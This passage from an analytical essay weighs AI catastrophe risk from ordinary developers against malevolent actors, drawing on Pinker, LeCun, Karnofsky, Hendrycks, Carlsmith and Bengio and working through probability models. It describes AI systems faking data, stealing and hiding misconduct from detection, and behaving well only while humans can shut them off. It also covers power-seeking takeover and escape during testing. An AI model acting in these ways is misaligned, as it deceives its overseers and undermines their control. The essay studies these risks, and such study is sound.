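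Pinker noticed the same lack of understanding in 2018, writing that recent advances had come from faster chips and bigger data rather than a better grasp of how intelligence works. He took this as a sign that general AI was far off, but it is equally a reason to doubt that the builders of a general AI would understand it. He also wrote that he knew of no projects to build AGI, although Goertzel had been leading one for years.

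To support his view of engineers, Pinker quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" because they just call it building bridges. But Russell has also made a point that counts against Pinker's side. In a passage quoted in Muehlhauser's reply to LeCun, he says that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, a factory control system that maximises output and minimises cost may pollute a nearby river unless its objective includes the river. This can happen without malevolence, which was Muehlhauser's main point against LeCun, who had written that a takeover would need an AGI "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable".

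Brooks's point about who worries is much weaker now than when he made it. Forlini notes that LeCun is now the only one of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award who isn't deeply concerned about AI's risks. Another of them, Yoshua Bengio, says in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that he "should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier" and had concentrated on the good side of his work. He is only one scientist, but he is describing what the first premise rules out, a leading builder who didn't see the danger. Defenders could fairly answer that he and several heads of AI companies see it now, but knowing that a technology is dangerous in general is much less useful than knowing which part of a particular system will fail.

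LeCun's own comments on the 2026 incidents also weaken the argument from competence. He told Forlini that the agents' test environments were "leaky and horribly designed" and that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. Ten years earlier he had thought a disaster would require many stupid engineering mistakes, and by his own account leading companies have since made some. The phrase "totally preventable" describes what a careful team could have done, but people deciding whether to trust ordinary teams need to know what those teams will actually do.

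This premise can be tested empirically. Before they test or release a model, developers could write down what they expect it to be able to do and how they expect it to fail. If serious failures regularly fell outside those predictions, the developers didn't understand what they had built.

### What tests can reveal

Karnofsky, who defended tool AI against Tallinn in 2011, later described how developers who test their systems could still end in disaster. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes, describes an imagined scenario, and he expects the details to be wrong. The developers in it behave much as Pinker would expect. They need a certain level of safety to sell anything, and they look for problems and fix the ones they find.

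The story begins with customer-service models that give false information or offend people. The companies train this behaviour away, and some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety. Later the companies set AI systems open-ended tasks, such as designing a car that outsells all others. Some systems fake data to make their own algorithms look good, and others exploit security holes to steal money. The companies train against this too, and the incidents become rarer.

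But a developer can penalise only the thefts that somebody detects, so this training equally favours systems that don't steal and systems that steal only when nobody will ever find out. In an imagined debate inside one company, a manager shows a chart of incidents falling almost to zero. A worried colleague replies that the chart would look the same if the systems had become better at avoiding detection.

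Karnofsky gives four reasons why a good test result may mislead:

- **The Lance Armstrong problem.** A system may be safe or merely good at hiding what it does, like the cyclist who seemed unusually clean for years.
- **The King Lear problem.** A system may behave well only while people have power over it, like Lear's daughters before he gave up his kingdom.
- **The lab mice problem.** Today's systems may be too weak to show the behaviour that researchers need to study.
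- **The first contact problem.** Nobody has any experience of systems far more capable than humans.

The King Lear problem is a form of Bostrom's treacherous turn, and it is the hardest problem for Pinker's argument. He expects engineers to test a system before they give it control, but every such test shows only how the system behaves while people can still switch it off. The jets in LeCun's analogy don't have this problem, because a test pilot can fly the real aircraft over the ocean and the engines run the same way with or without passengers.

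The difficulty arises only if a system can tell a test from real use and has a goal that gives it reason to behave differently in the two. Experiments are needed to find out whether both conditions hold. Karnofsky writes that his argument isn't "anywhere near watertight" and that misaligned AI may turn out to be more or less a non-issue. His scenario also assumes that very powerful AI arrives soon, in a world that has done little to prepare for it.

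Tests can also miss flaws even when a system isn't hiding them. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do. Researchers eventually found a weakness that let human amateurs beat it consistently. If a flaw like that can go unnoticed in a game with fixed rules, an assistant that does all kinds of work for millions of people is likely to have many unnoticed flaws too.

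Another of their examples supports both sides. Researchers at OpenAI were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text when they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward during a code clean-up. Nobody stopped the training overnight, and the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. This shows that gifted people make elementary mistakes, but anybody could recognise the result as wrong. Tests are much better at catching failures like this than failures that look like success.

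In 2011, Karnofsky thought that the danger lay mainly with the user and that competition between developers hardly mattered. In the later essay, however, training itself can produce a dangerous goal, and the two main causes of the disaster are competition and the difficulty of measuring safety. He still worries about misuse, for instance by an authoritarian government that steals a model, but he no longer finds developers' good intentions reassuring.

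He has ties to the industry. Forlini notes that he sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. His change of mind proves little by itself, but one reason for it is good evidence. Machine learning succeeded through trial and error, an approach he had thought hopeless.

A serious failure in public use would count heavily against the second premise if the model had passed tests for exactly that failure. So would a model behaving measurably better when it has signs that it is in a test. Researchers could also check the premise by planting a hidden flaw in a model and seeing whether testers who don't know about it can find it.

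### Whether builders can afford to wait

When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "A race starts today". Within weeks, the company's chatbot had threatened users. In an internal email, another Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that could be fixed later. Hendrycks and colleagues use the episode to argue that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, because rigorous safety procedures slow them down and they may lose their market to less careful rivals. They cite the Ford Pinto and Boeing's fatal crashes as earlier results of such pressure, and they consider a failure to stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. Their account of incentives is sound, but that account and a few corporate disasters are not nearly enough evidence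 for this ranking.

Suppose waiting would reduce the chance of a disaster by Δp, and the disaster would cost the developer L. Suppose waiting also carries a chance q of losing business worth G to a rival. A developer that considers only its own money will wait if Δp × L is greater than q × G.

The trouble is that L has a ceiling, because a company can't lose more than it has. Take a company worth $1 trillion that could reduce the chance of a disaster by one in a thousand by waiting six months. The delay is worth at most $1 billion to the company. If it also carries a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 billion of business, it costs $10 billion, so the company goes ahead. But if the disaster would cost the whole world $100 trillion, the same delay would be worth $100 billion to everyone taken together. (The figures are only an illustration.)

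Executives don't want to die either, as LeCun and Pinker could object, so L is much larger than the value of their shares. But this affects only executives who believe in the danger. The developer most confident that a system is safe has the least reason to wait, and may be the one who is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about publishing risky models, where the least cautious group can decide the outcome for everybody.

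One company's delay also reduces the world's risk by less than Δp if a rival will release a similar system anyway. In Karnofsky's imagined debate, the manager uses this argument against every precaution, from a pause to tighter security. The manager may be right each time, which is why Karnofsky wants standards that apply to all developers.

Defenders reply that liability and reputation make carelessness expensive. This is true for harms that a company survives and a court can assess. A jury held Ford liable for deaths in the Pinto, and the prospect of a similar verdict should make AI companies careful about ordinary accidents. It gives them much less reason to prevent a disaster that might leave no courts or no company to sue. Reputation has the same limit, and it also works only when customers can see the problem.

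Pinker's accident statistics are better evidence, but he credits "countless regulations" along with devices and design changes. The statistics show that a society with regulators can make technology safe, but not that developers would have done it unaided. LeCun's claim in Seoul also depended on proper safety standards, which someone has to set and enforce.

Removing competition wouldn't be enough either. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters happened with little competitive pressure, because organisations can fail from within. The person who understands a danger is often not the one who decides whether to go ahead. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, recently left and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear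 plants.

The third premise would be doubtful if developers found serious problems and still released their systems on schedule, or delayed only until a rival released something similar. Long delays that lost a developer its lead would support the premise. Developers' responses to their failures in 2026 are therefore direct evidence about it.

### Whether people can correct a failure

Defenders' arguments are strongest on the fourth premise. Pinker argues that without human cooperation an AI would be an "impotent brain in a vat". He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent AI that designs a faster chip for itself but still needs somebody to manufacture it, in a factory that needs energy and materials from all over the world. LeCun points out that any AI will run in a data centre with an off switch.

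*This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE* is a debate between the cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman and the podcaster Liron Shapira. Korman argued from experience of security failures that bad things can happen without killing everyone, "and then we get an opportunity to stop things". Shapira answered that he couldn't see anyone at the AI companies with a stop button. Korman thought that a rival company might raise the alarm and that, as a last resort, the US president could order a drone strike.

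The need for chip factories, which Naam raises, is a real obstacle to a very fast takeover but less of one to a slow takeover, because people may build the factories themselves for ordinary commercial reasons. Pinker's comparison of an AI to a brain in a vat is also less apt now that customers pay for agents that can use computers and the internet. Those customers already provide much of the human cooperation he thought an AI would lack. An off switch helps only if someone realises in time that they need to use it.

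Learning from failures works well in aviation because a crash, though terrible, does limited damage, everyone knows that it happened, and investigators can usually find the cause and have the other aircraft repaired. AI failures may be harder to learn from. In Karnofsky's story, the fixes remove the visible behaviour but leave its cause in place, and by the time people have diagnosed one incident, developers have greatly improved the AI behind it. Even a huge bank theft by several cooperating AI systems doesn't halt development, because some people call it an anomaly and others fear that another country will get ahead.

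Software is also harder to recall than aircraft. An airline can ground a faulty plane, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that anyone can copy an AI system, so a leak could put it permanently beyond its developer's control. The leak wouldn't itself be a catastrophe, but the developer could no longer withdraw the system if it proved dangerous.

The incidents of 2026 have so far fit Korman's expectations, since people found out about them and had a chance to respond. But each failure that people survive supports the fourth premise only for failures of about that size. The first three premises can be tested on existing systems, but only a catastrophe would decisively refute the fourth. Any earlier warning has to come from indirect signs, such as incidents that developers learn about from the victims, or failures that return after a supposed fix.

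## Arguments that malevolent or exceptionally capable actors are the greater danger

The case for trusting developers' competence and self-interest assumes that they want to avoid a disaster, which isn't true of everyone. LeCun's rule that people who realise something isn't safe "just don't build it" gives no protection against a malevolent actor, who would consider a test showing that a system is dangerous to be a success.

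### What intent changes

Yampolskiy concluded in 2015 that deliberate malevolent design is the most important problem in AI safety, although most research concerned systems that become dangerous through poor design. Sceptics could dismiss the dangers of poor design as side effects of particular designs that might never appear in real systems, but they can't say this about a system designed to be dangerous.

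A catastrophe also depends much less on bad luck when someone intends it. An ordinary team causes one only if its system acquires a dangerous tendency, its tests miss that tendency, and nobody can correct the failure in time, whereas a malevolent actor needs only the last of these. Suppose a system can perform a million tasks, one of which would be catastrophic. People with ordinary aims will rarely come across that task, but someone who wants a catastrophe will search for it. The difference is smaller for AI systems that do their own searching, because a system that optimises a badly chosen objective can also reach extreme results that nobody would find by chance.

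A malevolent actor might also keep a model with a reversed objective, which an ordinary team has every reason to discard. Yampolskiy points out that reversing one sign in a system's objective could make it maximise cancer cases instead of curing cancer. When OpenAI's researchers accidentally reversed a reward, the resulting model wrote sexually explicit text.

Other people's precautions also don't bind such an actor. *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) discusses a board of experts that would review research proposals and decide which might lead to AGI. A group with bad intentions would try to avoid the board. Liability won't restrain people who don't expect to survive, and a damaged reputation means little to people who want to be feared. Even if most developers learned to build safe systems and guarded them well, somebody else could still build an unsafe one and release it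 on purpose, which is the core of the voluntary deployment category.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, calls malevolent AI the strongest argument against people who doubt that AI is dangerous, because it seems that "nothing could be done" to stop someone from designing it. But this argument shows only that a catastrophe is possible, not that one is likely, which is the same gap Goertzel complained about in the case for accidental doom. The claim that "nothing could be done" is also too strong, because the designer needs computers, expertise or someone else's model, and people can restrict access to all of these.

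Some sceptics reply that a malevolent AI would be no worse than a malevolent human. Yampolskiy answers that people's resources are often enough to defeat human adversaries, but may not be enough against a more intelligent system that finds surprising ways to do harm. That is a good answer if the attacker has much better AI than the defenders, but it is less convincing if the defenders have the better systems, as they probably would if malevolent actors lag behind mainstream developers.

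### How many malevolent actors there are, and what they have

Pistono and Yampolskiy list eleven kinds of people and organisations that might create a malevolent AI. The list includes militaries, governments, corporations seeking a monopoly by illegal means, criminals, hackers, doomsday cults, psychopaths, people who want to die, and unethical safety researchers who create problems to keep their funding. They say it is important to understand how common such attempts will be, but they give no estimate.

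Few of these actors would want a catastrophe. Governments, corporations and criminals mostly want power or money, which are useful to them only if the world keeps functioning. A doomsday cult might welcome mass death, but it is unlikely that it could afford much computing power. The list also includes people who ignore caution because they want to prove that AI is harmless. They aren't malevolent, and critics expect ordinary teams to make the same mistake.

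Whether an AI or its makers count as malevolent also depends on who is judging. In Yampolskiy's example, an AI that correctly enforced Islamic State's version of Sharia law would seem malevolent in the West, and one that enforced liberal democracy would seem malevolent to Islamic State. He treats distinguishing a malevolent AI from a more effective weapon as an unsolved problem. The term covers many well-funded actors if it includes every state weapons programme, but probably only a few poorly funded ones if it is limited to people who want mass death, such as some cults. An argument that malevolent actors are the greater danger shouldn't depend on treating people who want mass death as if they had state budgets.

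Small numbers of dangerous actors are less reassuring if each can do more damage. Goertzel worried in 2015 that advancing technology lets fewer people, with less specialised knowledge, harm more of the population. He also granted Bostrom's point that AI could be easier to develop in secret than many other technologies because it may not need a visible build-up of new hardware, and that "genius hackers" might do it at home.

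Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, cite a 2024 figure of $100 million for training a leading model. With today's methods, that expense would keep most cults and criminals, though not most states, from training one. But it also makes a finished model more attractive to steal, and they note that the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe security breaches despite investing heavily in protection.

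A malevolent actor who can obtain an ordinary team's system doesn't need to match the team's money or talent. Yampolskiy expected developers to sell off-the-shelf AI and buyers to "just add goals". Pistono and Yampolskiy concede that open-source code could help people without much technical skill turn a safe product into a malevolent one. They add that more people have historically wanted to fix software than to damage it, although attackers still succeed often enough to worry about.

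This dependence weakens both the objection that malevolent actors are too weak to matter and the claim that they are the main danger. If a terrorist uses a stolen model to cause a catastrophe, it could have been prevented by stopping either the theft or the ordinary team's development of the model, so it makes little sense to assign the whole risk to one of them.

Malevolent builders also face the same control problem as everyone else. A military or terrorist group might develop a system in the mistaken hope of using it to threaten its enemies, and then be unable to stop it from killing everyone. That extinction would be an accident, even though the group built the system out of malice. Someone who wants only destruction can tolerate less control, but still needs the system to carry out their plan.

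### Average teams as too weak to be dangerous

Some people who fear an exceptionally capable actor believe that only a team far ahead of its rivals could build anything catastrophic. On this view, even careless average teams would be harmless because they lack the ability to build such a system.

This may well be true at a given moment, but it gives only temporary protection. If the leading developer can build a dangerous system this year and an average team is two years behind, the average team will be able to build one in about two years. The protection would last longer only if the gap kept growing or the leader stopped everyone else from catching up. Published research and stolen models tend to shorten the gap.

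The argument also doesn't account for the difference between building a powerful system and controlling one. In a passage that Goertzel quotes, Bostrom suggests that trial and error will help a great deal in building advanced AI but very little in controlling it. He thinks progress on control may depend more on extreme intellectual ability. Suppose building a dangerous system requires ability B and controlling it requires a higher ability C. The dangerous teams are those between B and C, because they can build the system but can't control it, while teams above C can build it safely. As methods spread, average teams will pass B, but they may not have reached C by then.

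Goertzel doubted that control depends so much on isolated brilliance, and he hoped that people would learn about it by building and studying early AIs. If people learn to control AI as quickly as they learn to build it, few teams will be able to build a system they can't control. If control takes longer to learn, average teams' lack of skill will protect people only until those teams improve enough to build such systems.

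### A lead as unchecked power

The other fear about an exceptionally capable actor is that its system will work as intended. The philosopher Simon Friederich, whom Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote, argues that people with a near-monopoly of obedient AGI could have power "far superior to that provided by any technology today". They could take control covertly, or manipulate whole populations into accepting them as leaders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human can be trusted with so much power.

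The group wouldn't have to start out malevolent. It might seize power because it feared what a rival would do, or a government might force its engineers to hand over control. An ordinary company could therefore become this kind of danger by succeeding. But the scenario requires a large lead that lasts long enough to use. It also requires AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume for the sake of argument.

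These two fears about capable actors lead to opposite views of who should build advanced AI. People who worry about teams that can build a system but not control it might want to restrict the work to an elite, but those who worry about unchecked power would see that elite as the problem.

Goertzel attributes "vanguardism", the proposal that an elite group should develop advanced AI, to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He quotes Bostrom's description of a tightly controlled international project whose scientists might have to live in isolation and communicate through a single vetted channel. Bostrom adds that such a project could in principle employ just one scientist while all of humanity sponsored it, perhaps through the United Nations General Assembly. Goertzel admits that Bostrom "does not come right out and say" that an elite group is the best way forward. His account of Yudkowsky's circle relies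 partly on his own impression that, in the Singularity Institute's early years, the informal plan was to gather brilliant people and build a friendly AI in secret.

The proposal has advantages. If governments could keep out competitors, the project would have no rivals to race and fewer employees who might leak its work. It could also choose people who took the control problem seriously. Bostrom's arrangement also partly addresses the worry about power, because it separates the few people who do the work from the many who decide its aims.

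Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer and educational technology developer, told Goertzel that it was nonetheless "the highway to tyranny". He expected that whoever had guns and money would control the chosen few, and that the AGIs would destroy most of humanity on their behalf. A vote in the General Assembly would do little to prevent this if the finished system obeyed only the people in the room with it.

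Pistono and Yampolskiy worry more about malice than most researchers do, but they are also wary of secrecy. They count a secretive project and the absence of qualified oversight among the design mistakes that could produce a malevolent AI, intentionally or not. Closed development would also help a group that wanted to build one stay hidden.

Goertzel's alternative was open-source development, which would draw on technical and moral insight from around the world. It would probably also produce several AGIs that balanced one another. He guessed that this would be safer than a single project, though he considered this debatable. But malevolent groups could also copy the code, so openness limits any one group's power by giving dangerous abilities to more groups.

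He also doubted that governments could enforce an elite monopoly. Controlling nuclear weapons already strains the political system, although they need specialised materials and have few commercial uses. AGI would be harder to restrict because so many businesses would want it.

### How making AI obedient can help the wrong people

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that reducing the danger from careless developers can increase the danger from malevolent users. They call an AI system "aligned" if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Ordinary developers work on alignment because a powerful misaligned system might take over from humanity while pursuing some other goal. But a person can carry out a long, complicated plan with an AI only if it reliably follows instructions. By making systems more reliable, alignment can also make them more useful to someone planning a catastrophe.

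Whether people can use an aligned AI system to harm others depends on whose goals it serves, not on the definition of alignment alone. If it serves the goals of one company or government, that group's members can use it against everyone else. If it serves the goals of everyone whose interests count morally, it should in principle refuse to help some people harm others.

People can change whom an AI system serves. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to a malevolent person, and training for harmlessness is meant to offset this by making the model refuse dangerous requests. But users often find ways around refusals, and anyone able to train the model further can remove them cheaply. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a method that uses one model's feedback to help train another,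 acknowledges that the method also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

A very capable agent might be able to resist misuse if its developers gave it that goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that customers may not want an assistant that resists their instructions. Safety researchers also have reason to hesitate, because they want people to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong. But if people can change an AI's goals, a thief or a dictator can replace good goals with bad ones. A system that protects its goals from everybody is harder for thieves to misuse, but much more dangerous if its developers gave it the wrong goals.

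Better alignment can lower the total risk of catastrophe even as it increases the risk from misuse. Suppose a powerful system is aligned with probability *a*. If it is misaligned, it causes a catastrophe with probability T, and if it is aligned, someone uses it to cause one with probability M. The total risk is then (1 − *a*)T + *a*M, which falls as *a* rises as long as M is less than T. For example, if T is 50 per cent and M is 10 per cent, raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the total from 30 to 14 per cent, but the part due to misuse rises from 5 to 9 per cent and becomes the larger share. These figures are invented, and the model ignores any change in M as alignment methods improve.

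Whether misalignment or misuse is the greater danger may depend on how well ordinary teams do their work. Their own systems are the main threat if they do it badly. Doing it well gives malevolent users more dependable tools and gives the teams themselves more power that they could abuse. Between these cases, a system could be obedient enough for someone to misuse it once with terrible results but not reliable enough to rule out an AI takeover.

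Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't conclude that developers should abandon alignment. They examined only a few techniques and call their conclusion speculative. They think research on making a model's behaviour stable under attack may avoid much of the trade-off, and they expect slower competition, independent assessments before release and clearer liability to reduce both dangers. They are less sure about publishing a model's parameters, which lets more people misuse the model but also helps independent safety researchers and makes it harder for a few organisations to keep the most powerful AI to themselves.

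## How the probabilities are calculated

People who accept the same arguments about ordinary teams and malevolent actors can still arrive at very different probabilities, because they combine their judgements differently. Some list the conditions that would all have to hold for a particular outcome. Others estimate the risk from one team or person, then work out the combined risk across a whole group. The method can change both the probability and which group looks more dangerous.

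### Tallinn's objection to conjunctions

Karnofsky and Tallinn ended their 2011 exchange about tool AI with a disagreement over numbers. Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's optimism as a belief that, barring a war or some other great disruption, three conditions would hold together with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

- The first AGI would be a planning tool like Google Maps.
- The tool would have no side effects, such as tapping extra resources or giving manipulative answers.
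- Nobody would use the tool to create a different kind of AGI.

Tallinn gave this combination a probability of less than 10 per cent simply because it contained "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1 per cent after considering other evidence.

If the three conditions are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 99.7 per cent for the combination to reach 99 per cent. Few forecasts about a technology that doesn't exist yet deserve that much confidence. But Tallinn's rule of thumb is also severe. A total of 10 per cent means about 46 per cent for each condition, so he was treating each one as slightly less likely than not before he looked at any evidence about it.

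Karnofsky said the summary wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. He expected most AGI scenarios to involve such a tool, but he gave more weight to the possibilities that narrower AI would make the Singularity Institute's work obsolete before AGI arrived, or that the whole discussion would look silly in 50 years. He also replied that anyone can reword a prediction to sound like a long list of conditions. He thought the scenario in which the institute's work turned out to be useful was the one that required too many conditions.

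He was right that counting conditions proves little, because the count depends on the wording. A more useful test is whether each condition is necessary and whether the same outcome could come about another way. Tallinn's three conditions are all necessary for the tool scenario, but humans might survive without all three, since another kind of AGI might also be safe. A low probability for the tool scenario therefore doesn't imply a high probability of catastrophe. Tallinn said only that the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster was "in double digits".

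### Carlsmith's six premises

A chain of premises can also support the case for danger. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain by having power over people. He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

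| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
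| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premise 3 concerns ordinary developers and is close to the claim that a team can follow standard methods in good faith and end up with a dangerous system that looks like a good product. Carlsmith gave it a probability of only 40 per cent because he expected tests to reveal many problems and developers to have strong reasons not to deploy a system they had doubts about. He also thought that a system would need a fairly specific set of incentives before it would pretend to be safe. But he thought developers might overestimate how well they could predict and control a very useful system, and that competition might lead some to deploy it despite their doubts.

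Premise 4 concerns what happens after deployment. Its probability is higher because it assumes developers already have dangerous systems that are tempting to use. Carlsmith expected the less responsible developers to use them first and put pressure on the rest. Multiplying his probabilities for premises 3 and 4 gives a 26 per cent chance that, if these systems are feasible and people want them, developers will unintentionally cause at least a trillion dollars of damage.

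The probability falls from 100 to 52 per cent in the first two rows because of doubts about whether anyone would build such systems by 2070, not because of any judgement about safety. Someone who now regards both premises as certain would get about 10 per cent from the original estimates for the other four. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, but his note gives no new figures for the separate premises.

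He warned readers not to rely on the exact number. His low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. The result is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, a system might escape during testing, before anyone decides to deploy it. The calculation leaves out misuse, so it can't show whether ordinary teams or malevolent actors are the greater danger.

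### Whether long chains make risks look too small

Carlsmith discusses several ways a chain like his can mislead, including what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the overall probability. Six premises at 90 per cent each give only 53 per cent. People may also not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too low a probability.

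An invented example shows how much the link between premises can matter. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, premise 3 has a 70 per cent chance of being true and premise 4 a 90 per cent chance. If it is easy, the chances are 10 and 40 per cent. The averages are 40 per cent for premise 3 and 65 per cent for premise 4, and multiplying them gives 26 per cent. But this is too low, because both premises are more likely when control is hard and so tend to be true together. The chance that both are true is 63 per cent if control is hard and 4 per cent if it is easy, which averages to 33.5 per cent. If premise 3 is true, the probability of premise 4 therefore rises from 65 to about 84 per cent. Carlsmith meant his 65 per cent to include any such adjustment, but nobody can tell from the number alone whether he adjusted enough.

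A shorter chain isn't necessarily better, because one broad premise can include several unstated conditions. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and still got about 5 per cent. He assigned 65 per cent to the systems becoming feasible, 35 per cent to safe ones being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 20 per cent to the dangerous ones then causing an existential catastrophe. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Yudkowsky's co-author Soares assigned 85, 95 and 95 per cent to the same premises, which gives 77 per cent. He thought this was still a little low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy.

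Carlsmith and Soares, who reached 5 and 77 per cent respectively, disagreed most about the last premise. Carlsmith gave people a good chance of containing the damage, while Soares gave them almost none. Both used the same three premises, so the number of premises can't explain the gap, and their dates for advanced AI explain little of it. Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's later safety plan, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3 per cent from the longer chain before looking at Carlsmith's figures, then revised it to about 4. He was slightly more optimistic about remedies than Carlsmith.

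Other critics think the chain makes the risk look too large. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. If he is right, Carlsmith's premises about power-seeking have less support than they seem to, which is a reason to lower their probabilities, though it doesn't show by how much.

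### From one actor to a whole group

Bengio put malicious use and unintended misalignment into a single calculation, in a blog post that answers a sceptic's questions. He asked readers to estimate four probabilities, on the assumption that regulation doesn't change:

- *P*A is the chance that, within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
- *P*B is the chance that someone will then deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
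- *P*C is the chance that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *P*D is the chance that existing defences will protect people even so.

The risk is then approximately *P*A × (1 − (1 − *P*B)(1 − *P*C)) × (1 − *P*D). The middle factor is the chance that at least one of the two dangerous events, B and C, happens. Bengio left the figures to a poll of experts.

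Because B and C each refer to anyone on Earth, both probabilities could be close to 1 even if almost everybody is careful and kind. Bengio mentions that somebody has already told an AI agent, as a joke, to destroy humanity. If *P*B is 95 per cent, raising *P*C from 10 to 90 per cent increases the middle part of the formula only from 95.5 to 99.5 per cent. The result then depends almost entirely on whether the defences work. The formula has only one figure for the defences, although those that stop a terrorist may not stop a misaligned system inside a company's own network. The formula is a reasonable way to estimate the combined danger of the two sources but a poor way to compare them.

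To compare them, it is better to begin with the risk per actor. Let *p* be the chance that one team causes a catastrophe in a year. The team avoids one with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* teams work for *T* years, and each year's result for each team is independent of all the others, the chance that every team avoids a catastrophe in every year is (1 − *p*)^(*nT*). The total risk is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*).

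When the calculated probability is small, it is close to *n* × *T* × *p*. Tallinn's point about conjunctions applies here on a much larger scale, since safety requires every team to succeed every year.

Bengio also suggests that cutting access to dangerous AI by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. With this formula, that is true only if the risk is fairly small to begin with. If a million people have access and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a catastrophe is almost certain. If only 1,000 such people have access, the risk is about 1 per cent. The risk still falls greatly, but by a factor of about 100 rather than 1,000.

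### An invented comparison

The figures in this example are made up. If ten ordinary teams each have an independent 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe over ten years is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18 per cent.

If each of fifty malevolent actors has a 1 per cent chance a year of obtaining a powerful system, and a 2 per cent chance of then causing a catastrophe, the risk per actor is 1 per cent of 2 per cent, or 0.02 per cent a year. Over ten years, the total risk from the fifty is 1 − 0.9998^500, or about 9.5 per cent.

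In this calculation, ordinary teams contribute almost twice as much risk as malevolent actors, even though a malevolent actor with a powerful system is ten times as dangerous as an ordinary team. This is because all ten teams have powerful systems every year, while on average only 0.5 malevolent actors obtain one.

The teams needn't be equally careful. If nine have a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent and the tenth has 1.1 per cent, the total is still about 18 per cent, but the careless team accounts for more than half of it. The total risk can therefore be substantial even if a typical team is very unlikely to produce a catastrophically dangerous system. Carlsmith expected more actors to become able to build advanced systems over time, and some of them to be overconfident or unusually willing to take risks.

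### Teams that fail together

The 18 per cent figure holds only if each team's risk is independent of the others'. This is doubtful because teams read the same research, hire one another's staff and train models in similar ways. Many smaller companies also build their products on the same few models. A flaw in the standard methods may therefore affect several teams at once.

In the extreme case, either all ten teams fail together in a given year or none does. Each team's yearly risk is still 0.2 per cent, but the group has one chance a year to fail instead of ten. The total risk over ten years is then 1 − 0.998^10, or about 2 per cent, so the malevolent actors, at 9.5 per cent, become the greater danger.

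The lower probability doesn't reduce the expected number of failures, because a failure that is one-tenth as likely now involves ten teams. A failure of all ten would probably also be harder to survive than a failure of one. Bengio hopes that a large and varied set of safe AI systems could help people fight a dangerous one, but if every leading system has the same flaw, there may be no safe ones to help.

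A more realistic case lies between these extremes. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the standard methods are sound and carry no risk, and a 10 per cent chance that they are flawed and give each team a 2 per cent risk every year. The average risk is still 0.2 per cent per team a year. But the total risk over ten years is 10 per cent of (1 − 0.98^100), or about 8.7 per cent, and it cannot exceed 10 per cent however long the teams continue. If the teams' risks were independent and known to be 0.2 per cent a year, the total would reach 45 per cent after thirty years. Much of the disagreement about ordinary teams concerns whether standard methods are sound, so this model fits the debate better than one in which each team's risk is independent.

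Malevolent actors can also depend on shared events. Suppose they can get a system only through a leak that reaches all fifty at once, and the chance of a leak is 1 per cent each year. Each actor's chance of getting a system is unchanged, but the total risk from them falls from 9.5 to about 6 per cent. It falls less than the risk from the teams did because each actor still makes a separate attempt after a leak.

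### Reversing the ranking

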